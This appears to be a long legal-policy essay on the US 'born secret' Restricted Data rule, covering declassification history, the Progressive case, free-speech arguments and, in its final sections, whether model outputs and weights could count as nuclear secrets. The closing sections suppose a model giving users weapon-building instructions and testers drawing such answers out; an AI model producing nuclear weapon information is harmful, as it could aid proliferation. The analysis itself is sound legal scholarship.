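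The public also loses little when warhead designs are kept secret, because they are offence-specific knowledge, meaning that their main use is to make a weapon. This argument is convincing for the designs themselves but much less so for the science around them. The working group agreed that in the 1950s and 1960s weapon technology had seemed good for little else. By 1970, however, lasers and computers had given some of it other uses, and universities and companies had taken up subjects that only the weapon laboratories used to study. The hardest case was a type of fusion research in which scientists use lasers or particle beams to ignite tiny pellets of fuel. It might one day run power stations, but it overlaps with weapon physics. Officials had carried out at least eight major reviews of its secrecy since the 1960s, four of them in the two years before the study. People in the fusion programme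 generally wanted more released, and people in the weapons programme generally resisted. Uranium enrichment is just as difficult a case, because it makes fuel for power stations as well as bombs.

These arguments could justify secrecy under any system, but the case for automatic secrecy depends on timing. Under ordinary classification, a researcher could describe a discovery to colleagues, or at a conference, before an official recognized its importance and classified it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, so there is no such delay. The working group thought that automatic secrecy often protects technology better for this reason, especially in its early stages. The great majority of the people it interviewed still found the rule valuable.

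Many of those people worked inside the weapons complex, where staff can consult guides and trained reviewers to find out what is secret. The rule closes the gap much less well outside the complex, because a private researcher who hasn't grasped the importance of an idea has no particular reason to keep quiet about it. The department can't act at once either, since it must wait for a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The working group itself recommended giving up the claim to private research.

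Defenders can also argue that a rule defined by subject gives fair warning, because people know when they are designing a bomb, but nobody outside the government can know what a classification officer has decided. The working group also valued the stability of a system based on a statute.

The warning is very broad, though. People can learn from the definition which subjects are sensitive, but they need the department's guides to learn which facts officials have released. In the mid-1990s there were more than 50 guides at headquarters and about 800 local ones. Narath's group wanted the public to understand the policy, but it admitted that officials could often explain why a fact should stay secret, or be released, only with arguments that were also secret.

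### Where the two reviews parted

The working group considered moving nuclear secrets into the ordinary classification system but recommended keeping Restricted Data, with amendments. It expected other countries to read such a move as a sign that the United States cared less about the spread of nuclear weapons, and it did not want to lose the advantages of automatic secrecy.

Narath's group proposed to end automatic secrecy by having Congress change the definition from "all data" on the listed subjects to all data "designated by the Secretary of Energy". The group said the strict rule had been appropriate when nobody knew where nuclear research might lead, but after four decades officials did know and had detailed guides to work from. It also thought the rule encouraged officials to keep too much secret. It wrote that the 1992 study had recommended the same reform, but the working group had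 proposed only to limit the definition to government information.

The second view seems stronger to me, and it came from people with security clearances who had no obvious reason to weaken the system. The scale of the harm, its permanence and the small peaceful value of a warhead design all justify keeping the design secret, but they justify it equally well when an official has to make the decision. Automatic secrecy adds something only while a discovery is too new for the guides to cover it. That advantage is greatest in a young field, and nuclear weapon design was no longer a young field by the 1990s.

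Congress has not changed the definition, but the department's practice has moved toward what Narath's group wanted. Under current federal regulations, to make an "initial determination" that new information is Restricted Data, the director of the department's Office of Classification must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk.

### From nearly everything to a smaller core

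The protected class did not start out narrow. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first release of atomic information, because it showed the world that the weapon worked. A few days later the government published the Smyth Report, a general history of the bomb project. The report could include a fact only if it was important for understanding the project or useful to science, and if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it. The fact also had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that a group of fifteen scientists could discover in a college laboratory within a year.

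That November the army asked seven senior scientists, led by Richard Tolman, to draw up a wider policy. They recommended immediately releasing basic science with little direct military use, and withholding information of immediate military use until the threat of atomic war had really fallen. For knowledge valuable to both science and weapons, the release date would depend on how likely war seemed. The committee did not think hiding science could make the country safer in the long run. It accepted that close control might be justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that the same policy could weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty years.

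The army had declassified only about 500 documents by the end of 1946. The Atomic Energy Act then put nearly all information about nuclear energy into the new category of Restricted Data, and required the five commissioners to approve each release. The commissioners partly avoided this requirement by listing fields of research that were unlikely to produce secrets. More than half of the technical papers that the commission's laboratories published in 1949 had no formal review.

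Most of the reduction followed the 1954 Act, with its easier "undue risk" test. Officials released most civil reactor technology from 1955 onwards. In August 1957 the United States and Britain jointly declassified research on controlled fusion, and by January 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was open. After releasing a subject, officials still had to go through the old documents on it. Quist gives figures for three of the larger reviews:

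| Review | Documents examined | Documents declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1956 | 30,773 | 10,916 | 35% |
| 1957 | 18,677 | 9,076 | 49% |
| 1971–1978 | about 2,782,000 | about 1,457,000 | 52% |

By the end of 1972 the commission kept substantial secrets only about weapons, naval reactors and the separation of certain isotopes, including uranium enrichment. In the mid-1990s the department estimated that it had declassified all of its basic science by 1953, all of civil nuclear power by 1959, about half of uranium enrichment by 1989 and about half of weapon technology by 1993. Half of a field of knowledge is hard to define, so the last two figures are best read as rough impressions.

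Another round of releases began in December 1993, when Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, disclosed that the government had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret. Some of those tests had released radiation into the environment. She also published information about plutonium production and stocks. Narath's review, part of the same effort, recommended 62 more topics for declassification.

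### Higher fences around fewer secrets

Narath's group also wanted tighter security for what remained. It listed 137 of the most sensitive topics, including parts of warhead design and the features that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Access would require a thorough background investigation and a proven need for the information for one's work, and the documents would need stronger physical protection. At the time, Defense Department staff could get access to most of this material after a check of government records. The group suggested either creating a new marking for it or moving it to Top Secret, a level the department rarely used because the handling rules were burdensome.

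People who commented on the review called this putting "high fences" around the truly sensitive subjects. The National Academy of Sciences had given similar advice in 1995. The working group had explained part of the reasoning in 1992, when it reported an almost universal belief that excess secrecy interferes with protecting the secrets that matter. The weapon laboratories and plants were giving full nuclear clearances to most of their janitors and painters, whether or not their work brought them near anything secret. If there were fewer secrets, fewer people would need clearances, and the government could check each person more carefully.

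The proposal was less radical than the phrase suggests. Its 62 topics for release were a modest number beside the thousands in the department's guides, though topics vary greatly in size. The group recommended little change for weapon design, except to let officials admit more often that particular materials are used in weapons.

### Do officials always draw the line too wide?

Critics often object that no class of secrets stays narrow, because the officials who define it have more to fear from releasing too much than from releasing too little. Defenders can reply that the Restricted Data category shrank for fifty years, and there is evidence for both positions.

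The reply is right about basic science and civil nuclear power. The government classified both as Restricted Data in 1946 and, by its own account, had released both completely within thirteen years. But Restricted Data began with almost everything in it, so it could hardly do anything but shrink. The releases also went furthest where people outside the weapons programme wanted the information. In the 1950s many of them wanted information about civil reactors, and there was no comparable demand for weapon secrets.

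Officials were much slower to release facts about the weapons programme that weren't about the weapons themselves. The working group reported that the total output of a plant that had stopped production in the 1960s was still secret in 1992. In another case, traces of a hazardous material turned up downstream from a weapons plant in Kansas City when the material's connection to the weapons programme was secret. The department decided to declassify that connection. Many interviewees said there was considerable overclassification, but they disagreed on what to release, and some thought the government had already released too much.

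Some of the secrecy had nothing to do with weapons. Quist recounts that in 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials ordered that records of wartime radiation experiments on people stay secret, giving reasons such as public relations and possible lawsuits.

At times the government has also expanded what it keeps secret. The two weapon reports that turned up in the Los Alamos library in the 1970s had been declassified in the large review shown in the table. In one 33-day session at Los Alamos, about 25 people examined 388,092 documents, or roughly 470 each per day. Congress's auditors later reported that 6 per cent of the documents declassified at the laboratory in 1973 should have stayed secret, while the department estimated 1 to 3 per cent for the whole programme. In 1979 the department decided to treat everything the programme had declassified as secret again until someone could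 recheck it. After similar mistakes in the 1990s, Congress required officials to check many old government records page by page for nuclear secrets before releasing them.

In 1981 Congress also created a separate category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which lets the department withhold some unclassified information, including weapon data it had declassified. By 1992 officials were considering applying the category to plutonium processing and several methods of enrichment. Narath's group estimated that limiting the category to security matters would remove the label from 80 per cent of the documents that carried it.

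The record shows that officials can greatly shrink a secret category when the law gives them a workable test and someone presses for release. There is less reason to expect them to do so unprompted. Defenders can fairly call the remaining core of weapon designs narrow, but for most of the fifty years the government kept much more than that secret.

### The tests, and a harmless example

Officials decide what to release by weighing risks against benefits. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter of the same work as Quist's history, brings together the tests that the department and its predecessors had used up to 1992. Officials should ask whether the information would:

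- help a country without nuclear weapons to get them, or a nuclear power to improve its own;
- help anyone produce fissile material;
- damage foreign relations or arms control, or harm national security in some other way;
- make the secrecy system itself less credible.

They should weigh the risks against the benefits of release to American science, industry and government programmes, the money saved on security, and the information's value to public discussion and education. Release can also help foreign relations or make the system more credible. There is no formula for adding these up. For some subjects the benefit had to clearly outweigh the risk, and for others the department kept secret only what was essential to defence.

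In the department's regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* tells officials to start from a list of subjects that are generally secret or generally open. They then consider, among other things, whether the information is already widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also told them not to classify anything if there was significant doubt about the need, nearly the opposite of the advice from Narath's group to err on the side of protection.

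Even the fact that a certain type of civil reactor exists, such as one cooled by gas instead of water, fits the definition of Restricted Data. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* explains that the Act in effect presumes that releasing such data would cause undue risk.

The risks of revealing that this reactor exists are tiny. Without dimensions or operating details, the fact would not help anyone design a weapon. Reactors can make plutonium, but nobody could learn how to use this one for that purpose just from knowing it exists. The benefits are much larger, since a company can't sell a reactor, and people living nearby can't argue about its safety, if nobody may mention it. Keeping it secret would also make the department look foolish. An official would release the fact, though the question wouldn't come up today because the department had released the whole field of civil reactors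 by 1959.

The answer could change if the reactor were a new type for submarines. Knowing that something works can be as valuable as knowing how it works. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the "big secret" had been that the bomb went off. The project had spent nearly two billion dollars without knowing whether it would. A rival navy that learned that a new kind of reactor worked could stop paying for the alternatives.

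## The case against secrecy from creation

Few critics of the Restricted Data rule deny that the government may keep its own weapon designs secret. Cheh, the law professor whose 1980 article set out much of the legal case against the rule, expressly accepted the government's authority over information it owns. She objected that the rule also applies to information that private people work out for themselves or find in print, before any official has looked at it. Other critics made the practical objections that the rule harms public debate and works badly when the government tries to enforce it.

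### Free speech

Cheh's main constitutional objection was that the Act is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a great deal of protected speech along with the speech it may properly forbid. The Act covers all data "concerning" its three subjects. Cheh thought that, read literally, this could include a college physics class discussion or daily news reports on the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. It could also include a study showing that nuclear plant workers run a higher risk of cancer.

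The requirement that a speaker have "reason to believe" the data will injure the United States or help a foreign nation does little to narrow the restriction. In 1941 the Supreme Court held, interpreting similar words in the Espionage Act, that helping another country is enough, even if the United States is not harmed. Scientists who publish a discovery for everyone's benefit know that foreigners will read it, so they could meet the requirement too.

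In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of certain communist organisations from working in defence plants. The Court accepted that Congress could guard against sabotage, but required it to use a narrower law. Cheh argued that the Atomic Energy Act had the same fault, because Congress had assumed that every piece of atomic information was harmful. Under ordinary classification, an official must at least decide that a particular disclosure could be expected to do damage. Floyd Abrams, a leading press lawyer, told the House Committee on Government Operations that it was "constitutionally unacceptable" for the government to claim that material was restricted by its nature instead of proving that publication would cause harm.

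The government can reply that it has never prosecuted a physics teacher. Cheh answered that people keep quiet because of what officials could do, regardless of what they have done so far. The government has a better reply in a 1973 Supreme Court ruling that a law's overbreadth must be substantial compared with its legitimate uses. Judges also prefer to uphold a law by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in 2023 with a ban on encouraging illegal immigration. A judge could similarly limit the Atomic Energy Act to weapon information whose release would do grave harm. So Cheh's argument is very strong against the definition as Congress wrote it, but it might not protect the publication of a warhead design.

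Whether the First Amendment protects such a design is a harder question. Cheh argued that explaining how to make a weapon is different from urging someone to use it. If speech lost protection whenever it made a harmful act easier, she wrote, the government could also suppress published formulas for nerve gas or discussions of successful terrorist methods. She contrasted such explanations with a 1972 case in which an appeal court upheld the convictions of men who had taught bomb-making to an organised group ready to attack.

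Eugene Volokh (2005), a law professor at UCLA, took up the general problem in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*. He would protect most published information that criminals can use, because honest readers usually have uses for it too, and because courts cannot reliably tell a malicious author from an indifferent one. He would allow the government to restrict such speech in three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use the information for a crime.
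- The information has virtually no lawful use.
- The information makes possible an extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

The last exception might well cover a usable hydrogen bomb design. It would not cover most of what the statute defines as Restricted Data, and someone would have to show that the particular information could do that much harm.

Congress itself took a narrower approach in 1999, when it made it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The offence applies only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends this. It applies whether or not the information is secret. A magazine that published a weapon design to make a political point would not commit it.

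### Prior restraint since 1971

The Pentagon Papers decision of 1971 still sets the standard for prior restraints. Justice William Brennan wrote in that case that "surmise or conjecture" about the consequences of publication can never justify a prior restraint. Cheh pointed out that Judge Warren had found only that the *Progressive* article "could" speed up another country's programme and "could possibly" provide enough information to build a bomb.

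She also thought judges should not weigh the two sides' interests case by case. A judge who asks whether the public needs one particular piece of data, given the harm it might cause, will nearly always answer no. The presumption against prior restraint exists to keep judges from deciding cases that way.

Defenders of the injunction rely on Justice Byron White, who observed in 1971 that Congress had not passed an "express and appropriately limited" law authorising such orders. The government argued in 1979 that the Atomic Energy Act was such a law. The Act does expressly allow injunctions, but is hard to call appropriately limited. Cheh added that no statute could lower the constitutional standard.

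Later decisions have left the question open. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review, but a private researcher has signed no such agreement. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected broadcasters who had aired an illegally recorded conversation about a matter of public concern, because they had taken no part in the recording. Neither case concerned weapon information that a private person had worked out.

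A 2016 appeals court ruling is closer. The State Department had used its arms export rules to stop a company, Defense Distributed, from posting files for 3D-printed guns online, and the court declined to suspend those rules while the lawsuit continued. Much as Warren had, it reasoned that a mistake against the government would be permanent, because the files would stay online forever once posted. It did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment. A government that goes to court early and argues that the harm is irreversible can still block publication for months or years without proving its case.

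### What citizens need to know

The editors of *The Progressive* told Warren the article would show people that the security they got from secrecy was an illusion. Morland wrote that he was attacking the power of a few experts to declare subjects off limits. He thought this power protected the weapons programme from criticism. Warren could not see why the public needed technical details for that debate.

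In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired the New York City Bar Association's committee on atomic energy, told Congress that electronics, chemistry and the aircraft industry were just as important to defence as atomic energy, yet the government had not singled them out for special secrecy. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes his explanation that atomic secrecy was "the special price we are paying for the fright and the shock" of 1945.

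The critics' best evidence concerns safety and health, where the government hid nuclear tests, radiation experiments on people and the source of a pollutant near Kansas City. Cheh cited a case in Hawaii, where residents sued to make the Navy publish a study of the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons near Pearl Harbor. In 1979 a federal judge ruled that publishing it would conflict with the Restricted Data provisions. The Supreme Court also sided with the Navy, in 1981, because the law did not require it to publish classified information about where it kept nuclear weapons.

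But all of this was the government's own information, as Cheh acknowledged about the Hawaiian case, and officials could have kept most of it secret under ordinary classification. These examples are good evidence that nuclear secrecy has harmed the public, but weaker evidence against the government's claim to private ideas.

Automatic secrecy makes the problem worse, because information stays secret until someone acts to declassify it. The critics also have a point that Warren was too quick to separate technical facts from political ones. People who live near a weapons plant may need to know what it makes to judge what it might release, or whether the country needs it. Warren was right on the narrower point that they do not need a working design for a bomb.

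### Enforcement and the no-comment policy

Officials normally refuse to say whether anything published about nuclear weapons is correct. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, Energy Department security rules in 1980 forbade government weapon experts to publicly confirm or deny the accuracy of any article on weapon design that had appeared or might soon appear. If a cleared scientist confirmed a published claim, the confirmation was classified. Defenders of secrecy are right that official confirmation helps countries that are still unsure, and the policy follows from that point.

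The policy grew out of earlier efforts to keep insiders quiet. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked everyone who had worked in its programme, which meant most American atomic physicists, to stop discussing thermonuclear reactions in public. As Cheh recounts, the request covered even unclassified facts, because listeners might take an insider's remarks as a clue to what the commission was doing.

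That spring *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a consultant to the commission who later became the government's star witness against *The Progressive*. The editors believed that physicists everywhere already knew its technical content. The commission asked for cuts, and the magazine reluctantly agreed. It then destroyed every copy of the original, along with the type and printing plates, under official supervision. The magazine described the episode in its May issue, so even a private request drew attention to the subject.

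A lawsuit makes the government reveal much more, because it has to persuade a judge that the writer's account is accurate enough to be dangerous. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, swore in 1979 that Morland's article "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of the weapon. Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt of Livermore, along with the Argonne physicists, told the House Committee on Government Operations that the government should have classified the public affidavits by Brown and Jack Rosengren. The Energy Department answered that it had reviewed Rosengren's and found it unclassified. The department's own rules barred weapon experts from telling a reporter what the affidavits said.

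The government can file its evidence under seal, as it did with most of it in 1979. That hides the details, but everyone can still see that the government thought the article worth suing over.

Enforcement also falls mainly on people who ask for advice, because writers who don't ask are much harder to stop. Morland's first article for the magazine, in February 1979, contained some details of how the government produced hydrogen bombs, and officials raised no objection. Cheh presumed that they had not known about it beforehand, whereas they did know about the second. She called this one of the absurdities of the rule, since the government can stop only what it hears about in advance, and it could not constitutionally screen everything Americans publish.

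The no-comment policy does harm even when nobody goes to court. Officials can't correct false claims about the weapons, and the scientists who know most about the weapons can't join the argument. The Energy Department kept the Argonne physicists' letter to Senator Glenn classified long after newspapers had printed it. In autumn 1979 an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, told a reporter that the department was no longer trying to control the letter's circulation, but the department didn't release it until 19 March 1980, the day before the House Committee on Government Operations took testimony on the case. Livermore investigated DeWitt over information in an affidavit he had written for the magazine's case, although the department had reportedly declassified that information by January 1980.

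The department's later regulations kept the no-comment rule. Officials also had to consider declassifying a fact once an authoritative or credible disclosure had appeared, which removes some of the absurdity but leaves the decision with them.

The department said in June 1980 that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism", because judges had granted the orders it wanted against *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian*. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, pointed out that the information had come out anyway. He asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether threatening to use the law worked better than using it. Fygi replied, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." He later denied that frightening scientists was a deliberate policy.

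Fygi's admission points to the strongest practical defence of the rule, which is that a threat can keep people quiet without a lawsuit, and so without confirming anything. But the threat works partly because nobody knows whether the government would win. McCloskey, a former prosecutor, thought the government could not convict anyone in such a case, and he called the situation "a rule of men, not of law".

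### A boundary outsiders cannot see

People who want to obey the law need to know which facts officials have released, but the guides containing this information are often secret. In 1957 Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress that only the officials who handled declassification knew for certain what had been released. He said outsiders did not dare publish anything "except what they know to be stale".

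Enrico Fermi described in 1949 how secrecy affected his teaching. He wanted to give his students at the University of Chicago some background on atomic energy, and he had a fair idea of what was secret. But he dreaded having to refuse to answer a question in class, so he avoided the subject. He compared the secrecy to a blank wall and said that nobody knows "exactly where the wall begins".

Asking officials whether a subject was classified could put an editor at greater legal risk than not asking. Jerome Luntz, who edited the trade magazine *Nucleonics*, described this problem to Congress in 1954. Suppose he asked the commission about an article and it told him that the subject was classified. If a foreign author then sent him an article on the same subject, Luntz would have "reason to believe" that it contained Restricted Data, and he wanted to know what would happen to him if he printed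 it.

Defenders say the law gives fair warning of what it prohibits. That is true for someone designing a complete weapon, but not for people whose work has both peaceful and military uses, or for writers who rely on what the government has already published.

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the research company KMS Fusion, applied in 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets for fusion energy. The government put the application under a secrecy order for four years because it contained Restricted Data. When the Patent Office later refused the patent because it considered the pellets useful only in weapons, the Energy Department took Brueckner's side, and in 1980 he won on appeal. If two government agencies could disagree about whether an invention counted as weapons technology, an outsider could hardly have been certain.

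Even the government's experts had trouble telling what was classified. McCloskey counted nine people, six of them government employees, who believed they were using published information in letters or papers that the department then classified. One was Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student who had based a paper on a weapon report he found on the open shelves at Los Alamos.

The department could have reduced this uncertainty by publishing its declassification decisions. When Cheh asked in 1979, the only list available was more than six years old, and the department itself called it "obsolete". It has since published a fuller one, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present*. Anyone who repeats only what is on that list is fairly safe. But the list cannot include new ideas, and the rule is unusual because it covers them.

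### What Congress was told, and what it did

Congress had heard proposals to narrow the rule since the early 1950s. Ruebhausen suggested in 1953 that atomic data should be unrestricted by default, except for defined categories such as weapons and anything else the commission specifically found dangerous. In 1956 a panel that had studied the peaceful uses of atomic energy for Congress recommended limiting automatic secrecy to nuclear weapons. The commission replied that the existing rules had not delayed civil nuclear power, and Congress did not change the definition.

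After three days of hearings in 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations made no formal findings or recommendations on Restricted Data. The Justice and Energy Departments had refused to answer many of its questions while the *Progressive* case was unsettled. The final settlement in September made about 95 per cent of the secret filings public, but the committee had not received them by its deadline. It promised a further report once it had read them. In the meantime, it said that its inquiry cast doubt on the "fitness and fairness" of classification practices, and warned that the Atomic Energy Act might be left "virtually unenforceable" if nobody was prosecuted. Richardson Preyer, who had led the inquiry, had lost his seat in the November election.

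McCloskey had introduced a bill based on a proposal by Alexander DeVolpi of Argonne. It would have taken lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, out of the definition of Restricted Data. A private person would have committed a crime only if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The bill would have answered most of the complaints about vagueness. But it would also have left the government with no power over a dangerous design that someone derived from public sources and published without meaning harm. The Energy Department opposed any major change to how the Act was enforced, and Congress did not pass the bill.

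In 1994 Congress set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to study the whole secrecy system. Its unanimous 1997 report described secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commission's main proposal was a law to govern ordinary classification, which still depended on presidential orders. The law would require officials to weigh the public's interest in each piece of information, and most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them longer.

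Moynihan's commission wanted ordinary classification to have a basis in statute, as Restricted Data already did. But a statute had not kept Restricted Data narrow, so the wording of any new law would have mattered a lot. Moynihan introduced a bill with Senator Jesse Helms, and a Senate committee approved a version in 1998, but neither house passed it. In 2000 Congress created a board that advises the president on declassification but cannot release anything itself. The definition of Restricted Data is still the one Congress wrote in 1954.

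## The view that the Atomic Energy Act already covers AI outputs

The definition of Restricted Data has stayed the same since 1954, but computers can now write new text on every subject it covers. In a 2025 blog post, *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argued that the definition already applies to that text. On their account, a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it was trained only on public documents, and the government would need no new law to intervene.

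Zhang and Henderson rely heavily on the 1979 ruling against *The Progressive*, which treated parts of Morland's combination of public facts as Restricted Data. Because language models also combine material from many sources, Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability when the result is a nuclear secret. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs, and that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before anyone had broken the law.

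A prosecutor would have to prove every element of the communication offence, and some are much harder to prove than others.

### Whether an output is data

The Act covers "all data" on its subjects and sets no requirement about who or what produced it. The Energy Department's regulations, in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define information as "facts, data, or knowledge", separate from the medium that contains it. Under the regulations, electronic text in any form can contain secrets. A chatbot's reply fits these definitions as easily as a typed report does.

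Models also generate false information, and the Act does not specify whether an incorrect design counts as Restricted Data. Under the regulations' "undue risk" test, a design that could not work should stay unclassified. Most users and developers could not tell whether a design would work, so someone with a security clearance would have to check.

A bigger obstacle is that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must make a written decision about private information. The department must then announce that decision in the Federal Register, though it can leave out the details. The rule covers information generated "by persons in the United States". A model is not a person, so officials would have to attribute the text to the developer or the user. If a model arrived at a fact already listed in their secret guides, officials might try to avoid the procedure by arguing that only the medium was new.

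### Who communicates it

The main offence, in the U.S. Code, applies to "whoever" has possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data and communicates it to another person. A company that runs a model on its own servers is the most likely defendant, because it controls the model that writes the reply and it sends that reply to the user. It can't easily compare itself to a telephone company, which carries messages that its customers wrote. But the company's employees have usually never seen the reply, so a court would have to accept that a company can communicate a secret that none of its employees know.

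The person who asked the question commits a crime by receiving Restricted Data only if they actually intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, although Zhang and Henderson's summary of the Act suggests that "reason to believe" is enough. A curious user has therefore probably committed no crime by reading the answer. But a user who forwards it to a friend has communicated it in the ordinary sense, and the weaker "reason to believe" test then applies.

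Quite possibly neither the company nor the user commits the offence, because the company sends the text without knowing what it contains and the user, who does know, tells no one. An injunction would suit the government better than a prosecution, since an injunction concerns future conduct. Once officials had told a company what its model was producing, the company could no longer say it did not know.

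### Whether a warning gives "reason to believe"

AI developers often warn about their own products. In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote that it had warned a year earlier that advanced models might pose real risks within two or three years, in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It now believed the industry was "substantially closer to such risks". Zhang and Henderson think the government could use statements like this against a developer. In their reading, Judge Warren took the editors' "reason to believe" as given once he had found the information potentially harmful, and a developer that had predicted the harm would be even easier to convict.

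A general warning seems weak evidence to me. The statute requires reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, which points to particular data. Anthropic's warning was about what a whole class of future models might do across several kinds of weapon. The editors of *The Progressive* had read the article they wanted to print, and officials had told them it would help other countries. A developer would be in a similar position if it released a model after its own testers had extracted a working design from it.

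Under Zhang and Henderson's reading, a company that tested for nuclear risk and published its worries would also face more legal danger than one that never tested.

Some developers may also be subject to the lighter disclosure offence, since the U.S. Code applies it to federal contractors and several leading AI companies have held defence contracts. But a contractor must "knowingly" communicate the data, so the offence would be hard to apply to an answer that no employee had seen.

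### Whether public sources are a defence

The Act exempts data that the government has declassified, but does not mention data that anyone can find in a library. In 1979 the government conceded that some of Morland's material was public, but said the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

The department's regulations now divide this compilation argument into two forms. In classification by "association", combining two or more unclassified facts in a specific way produces a classified statement. A model could do this by connecting remarks in two physics papers. In classification by "compilation", a large number of often similar facts become worth protecting because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. A model could produce such a collection by gathering everything in print about a subject into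 an orderly survey.

But under the same regulations, wide public knowledge and any significant doubt weigh against classifying information. A developer could also argue that it had no reason to expect harm from facts that any foreign government could look up. So public availability is a good argument against both classification and guilt, but not a complete defence. Zhang and Henderson's "high chance" of liability seems overstated, because most answers drawn from public text repeat information that is already public.

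### Whether model weights can be secret

Zhang and Henderson go further and suggest that the weights themselves might be "born secret". They think this could happen to an open-weight model if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from it, and that the weights would become secret when training encoded the information. They think a closed model may be different because its developer can filter its outputs, in which case only the outputs would be secret.

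The regulations partly support the idea that weights can be classified. They define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which could describe a file that yields a weapon design when someone asks for one. But the distinction between open and closed models is hard to justify. A classified report is still classified when locked in a safe. If the weights of an open model contain Restricted Data, so do identical weights on a company's private server. A filter only affects whether the company communicates that data.

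It is also unclear what "contains" means for a model. A model that reproduces a memorised passage contains it in a fairly ordinary sense. Another model might have learned only general physics but be able to work out the same result when asked, as a trained physicist could. If that ability were enough, the government could claim any sufficiently capable model, along with all its peaceful uses. Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret, but information in a model is usually spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody could remove it as cleanly as a paragraph from a document.

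If weights did count, the consequences would depend on what a person did with them:

- A developer planning to publish the weights would need the Energy Department's review first, because the regulations require it of anyone who holds matter that potentially contains Restricted Data and is intended for public release.
- Someone who downloaded them out of curiosity would probably commit no crime, but might commit one by uploading a copy for others.
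- A tester who drew out a secret answer could face trouble for sending it to a colleague, or even for reporting it to the developer. If the tester had a security clearance, the no-comment policy would also forbid confirming in public that the answer was right.

Testers already face this problem in biology. According to Lawfare, people who evaluate models for dangerous biological knowledge must either work only with American citizens, which makes the evaluation worse, or risk breaking export law.

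### Three cases

Suppose a user asks a closed model about a weapon and gets a largely correct answer that no single publication contains. The answer is probably data under the Act, and the developer sent it. The government would have difficulty showing "reason to believe", since the first such answer would most likely be an accident. If the Energy Department then warned the developer and the developer changed nothing, the government would have about as good a case as it had in 1979. The developer could comply by blocking that kind of answer, so the dispute might never reach a court.

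Suppose the developer has published the weights, and six months later a user running them at home gets the same answer. The developer does not control the user's computer and sent nothing that day. If it communicated Restricted Data at all, it did so when it uploaded the file, and the government would have to show what the developer had reason to believe then. The user has told nobody. An injunction could make the developer take down its own copy but would not remove the copies already on other people's machines. The Act would therefore be most useful against an open-weight model before release, when officials would also have the least evidence about what people could get from it.

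The law applies most strangely to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through long tasks on their own. Suppose a company gives an agent a problem in materials research, and the agent runs its own calculations and saves a result that happens to be important to weapon design. The result is new data on a listed subject, so no compilation argument is needed. On the government's reading, it is secret at once, even if it sits in a log file that nobody ever opens. Passing the file to another agent does not communicate it to an "individual or person". An engineer who finds the file and emails it to a customer may commit an offence, but only if the engineer has reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson single out such systems as needing evaluation, since the law does not say when a synthesis becomes secret.

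Whether models can derive such results is a separate question. If they can, the results would very easily count as secret, but the criminal law would hardly ever apply.

### Objections from the statute, free speech and precedent

Congress wrote the Act for people and institutions. It never settled whether the Act was meant to cover private physicists, so it is very unlikely to have formed a view on software. Courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Recent Supreme Court decisions also make it harder for an agency to extend an old statute. In 2022 the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

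This objection is strong against the claim that a whole model is secret, because that claim would give the Energy Department power over a large industry that the Act has never mentioned. It is weaker against a claim about a single output, because a company is legally a person, and a person who sends a secret is still the sender when the machine used to send it is new.

The free-speech objection is harder to assess because the Supreme Court has never decided whether AI output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. But the First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it harder for Americans to receive communist mail from abroad, relying on the recipients' rights rather than the foreign senders'. On that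 reasoning, a user could have a right to read a model's answer even though the model has no rights.

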